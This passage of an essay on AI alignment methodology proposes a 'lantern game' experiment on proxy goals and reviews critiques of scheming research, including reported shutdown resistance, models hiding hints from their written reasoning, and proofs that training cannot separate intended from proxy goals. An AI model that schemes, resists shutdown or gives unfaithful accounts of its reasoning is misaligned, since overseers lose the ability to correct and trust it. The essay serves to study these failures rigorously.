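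Mixed results are also likely, and they would be harder to interpret because the differences between the two kinds of training have opposing effects. Two of these effects could cancel out in this game but not in another.

The experiment would also provide weaker evidence about pretraining than about fine-tuning, because records of one game are much narrower than ordinary text. To test pretraining more directly, the laboratory could mix the records into a large general corpus, at perhaps one document in a thousand, and train a model on it from scratch. The model might then learn from other text what people usually do with lanterns, as small models learned the right rule for English questions from other sentences.

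### Lessons from research on apes

The lantern game needs these controls because researchers have misread goal-like behaviour before. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize experiments on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI system to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

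Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her teachers took this as a new phrase, but they hadn't estimated how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

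Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in the scheming research. Many claims rest on anecdotes, studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theory is weak or unclear, and researchers describe models as having beliefs and intentions that the results don't support. In one chess study, an unexpected move could count as a "hack" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also just have played badly.

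Another of their examples is a test in which researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down. If the model sometimes carries on, the result sounds like resistance to being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story, such as one where the model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a later investigation that traced much of the reported shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

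By these standards, a network's own account of its goal in the lantern game would count for little. A base model asked what it wants will continue the text with a likely answer, and an assistant may repeat what it was trained to say about itself. Written reasoning is somewhat better evidence but still incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues mention an experiment in which models changed their answers because of a hint and often left the hint out of their reasoning. If a network wrote "I must find the lantern" and then walked past it, its route would be better evidence of what it had learned than its written reasoning.

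A single transcript is weak evidence, as "water bird" was, because outputs vary from one attempt to the next and someone who reads enough of them will find a striking one. If the prompt said "explore the building" and the network went east, that would also be weak evidence, because going east is a reasonable way to explore a building.

Scoring can also mislead. When Gupta and colleagues had different judging models re-score the same responses under slightly different rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets and found misalignment in 5.88 and 4.52 percent of its coherent answers. A researcher who ignored this background rate could attribute it to something specific in the training data. The lantern game avoids judging models, but it still needs a comparison network trained on an unrelated game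 to show how often any extra training disturbs a model's choices.

### Replies to the criticism

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized experiments welcomed the paper and accepted much of it, but argued that the need for controls depends on the experiment's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in practice. To show that a model has a sophisticated ability, one clear demonstration can be enough. Controls matter least when researchers are looking for a counterexample to a claim such as "this model always follows its rules".

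This reply is sound. One skilled network that walked past the lantern and took the long way to the east end would show that next-token training can produce the failure. Showing that the method usually does so, or does so less often than reward training, would require the full experimental design. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, the blogger harrymayne1 similarly argues that a demonstration can establish that a threat is worth worrying about, but its frequency and impact should decide how much effort it gets. He concedes that frightening demonstrations probably bring in more money and talent than they misdirect, but warns that exaggeration damages the field's credibility and makes progress harder to measure.

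The dispute over wording is less settled. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without being one. The same researcher replied that this comparison supports attributing beliefs and desires to the character, because users mostly deal with the character. For the lantern game, both sides could accept "the network reaches the east end by whatever route is open", which describes the behaviour exactly but does not settle who or what has the goal.

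People can also make the opposite mistake, which the neurobiologist Gilestro calls the mimicry trap. They concede that an unfamiliar entity has done something that would normally count as evidence of intelligence, then dismiss it as imitation or surface patterning. In the lantern game, a critic could call any route "just a continuation of the expert's play". That is a competing explanation only if it predicts a different result in advance, such as getting stuck at the locked door.

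Later work has turned to incidents in real use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) takes this approach and accepts that experiments have lacked hypotheses and have often measured ability rather than tendency. Such incidents show what happens outside a contrived scenario. They are poorly suited to testing whether goal failures carry over to language models, though, because outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to say which proxy it could have learned, or at which stage.

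### How much do 200 test cases show?

Suppose one trained network faces 200 forks, each with one door towards the lantern and another towards the east end, and chooses the east end 150 times. The laboratory has three hypotheses, each with a rate that it fixed beforehand. Networks trained deliberately to reach the east end chose it 80 percent of the time, reference networks trained on separating levels chose it 10 percent of the time, and a guesser would choose it 50 percent of the time. If each choice is independent, the log-likelihood of k choices of the east end out of n, at rate p, is

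log L = k · ln p + (n − k) · ln(1 − p)

This leaves out a term for the order of the choices, which is the same for all three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Predicted rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned the proxy | 0.8 | −113.9 |
| The network learned the intended goal | 0.1 | −350.7 |
| The network is guessing | 0.5 | −138.6 |

The proxy hypothesis scores highest, 24.7 above guessing, which means the observed choices are about 50 billion times as probable under the proxy hypothesis as under guessing. It also fits well in absolute terms, since even a rate of exactly 0.75, chosen after seeing the data, would score only −112.5.

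The figure of 50 billion greatly overstates the strength of the evidence because it assumes 200 independent choices, and the levels may come from a few templates. With four templates of 50 forks each, for example, the network could go east every time in three templates and never in the fourth. The total would still be 150, but the network would have learned something about the templates that none of the three hypotheses describes. The laboratory should therefore write many kinds of level and report the results for each kind.

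A bigger problem arises if the laboratory wants to draw a conclusion about the training method. All 200 choices come from one training run, and another seed might have produced a network that went for the lantern. Even if the 200 forks proved that this network had learned the proxy, they would provide only one result about the method. That result is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the method produces the proxy in 90 percent of runs as it is if the method does so in 50 percent. Testing the same network on more forks would not raise this ratio.

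More training runs raise the likelihood ratio. If nine of ten networks learned the proxy, the ratio would be 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40. Even if all ten did, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a method that produces the proxy in only about 74 percent of runs. The simplest valid analysis would give each training run a single score and compare the runs.

A result in learning theory has the same structure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, ask how to check whether a system that meets the requirements used in its training also meets others of the same kind. They sample at two levels, first drawing N new requirements and then k examples to test each one. To estimate the gap in performance to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to take

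N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 requirements with only 10 examples each. Extra examples reduce one source of error, which is at most 1/(4k), but leave the error from having sampled too few requirements. No laboratory could afford 3,506 training runs, and these numbers come from a cautious general guarantee that does not apply to training runs directly. But the same reasoning favours spending a budget on more runs, base models and proxies before adding more forks for each network.

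### Goals that training cannot tell apart

The column with no separating levels has a limit that no number of runs would remove. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give it a precise form. Let U be the goal that training rewards, Ũ another goal, and S the set of training situations. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation σ:

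argmax E[U | π, σ] = argmax E[Ũ | π, σ] for all σ in S

Here π is a policy, E is its expected score, and argmax selects the policies with the highest score. The goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for Ũ scores very badly on U. With the lantern always at the east end, "reach the lantern" and "reach the east end" meet both conditions.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. They consider an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal, Ũ, in every situation. In training, whatever is best for Ũ is also best for the intended goal, U, so the agent is optimal there and the method may output it. The agent does very badly on U in the situation where the goals diverge.

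Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare separating levels assumes that training stops slightly short of perfect. In the ambiguous case, even perfect training on correct feedback does not rule out a goal failure. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that only answer questions, so a predictor is not exempt.

The theorem depends on the training method being "indifferent", meaning that, as far as developers know, it could output any of the optimal agents. In practice, training methods favor some optimal agents over others. CoinRun agents trained with different seeds all ran to the right, although seeking the coin would have earned as much reward. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that networks will learn the proxy, only that developers can't rule it out from correct feedback alone. The lantern experiment would measure which goal each kind of training favors.

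In the lantern game, the laboratory can end the ambiguity by moving the lantern. Friedl and colleagues also describe a case where the ambiguity can't be ended. An AI system learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward. They lead to different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer can't label that code correctly. If the engineer made predictable mistakes during training, every optimal agent would learn to repeat them, but the fault would then be in the feedback.

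The same reasoning limits what the tests can establish. A network that reaches the lantern in every test level might have learned to reach lanterns in any building, or only in buildings with fewer than 40 rooms. If no test building was that large, both goals fit all the results. The laboratory can rule out the second goal by testing larger buildings, but some other untested exception will always remain.
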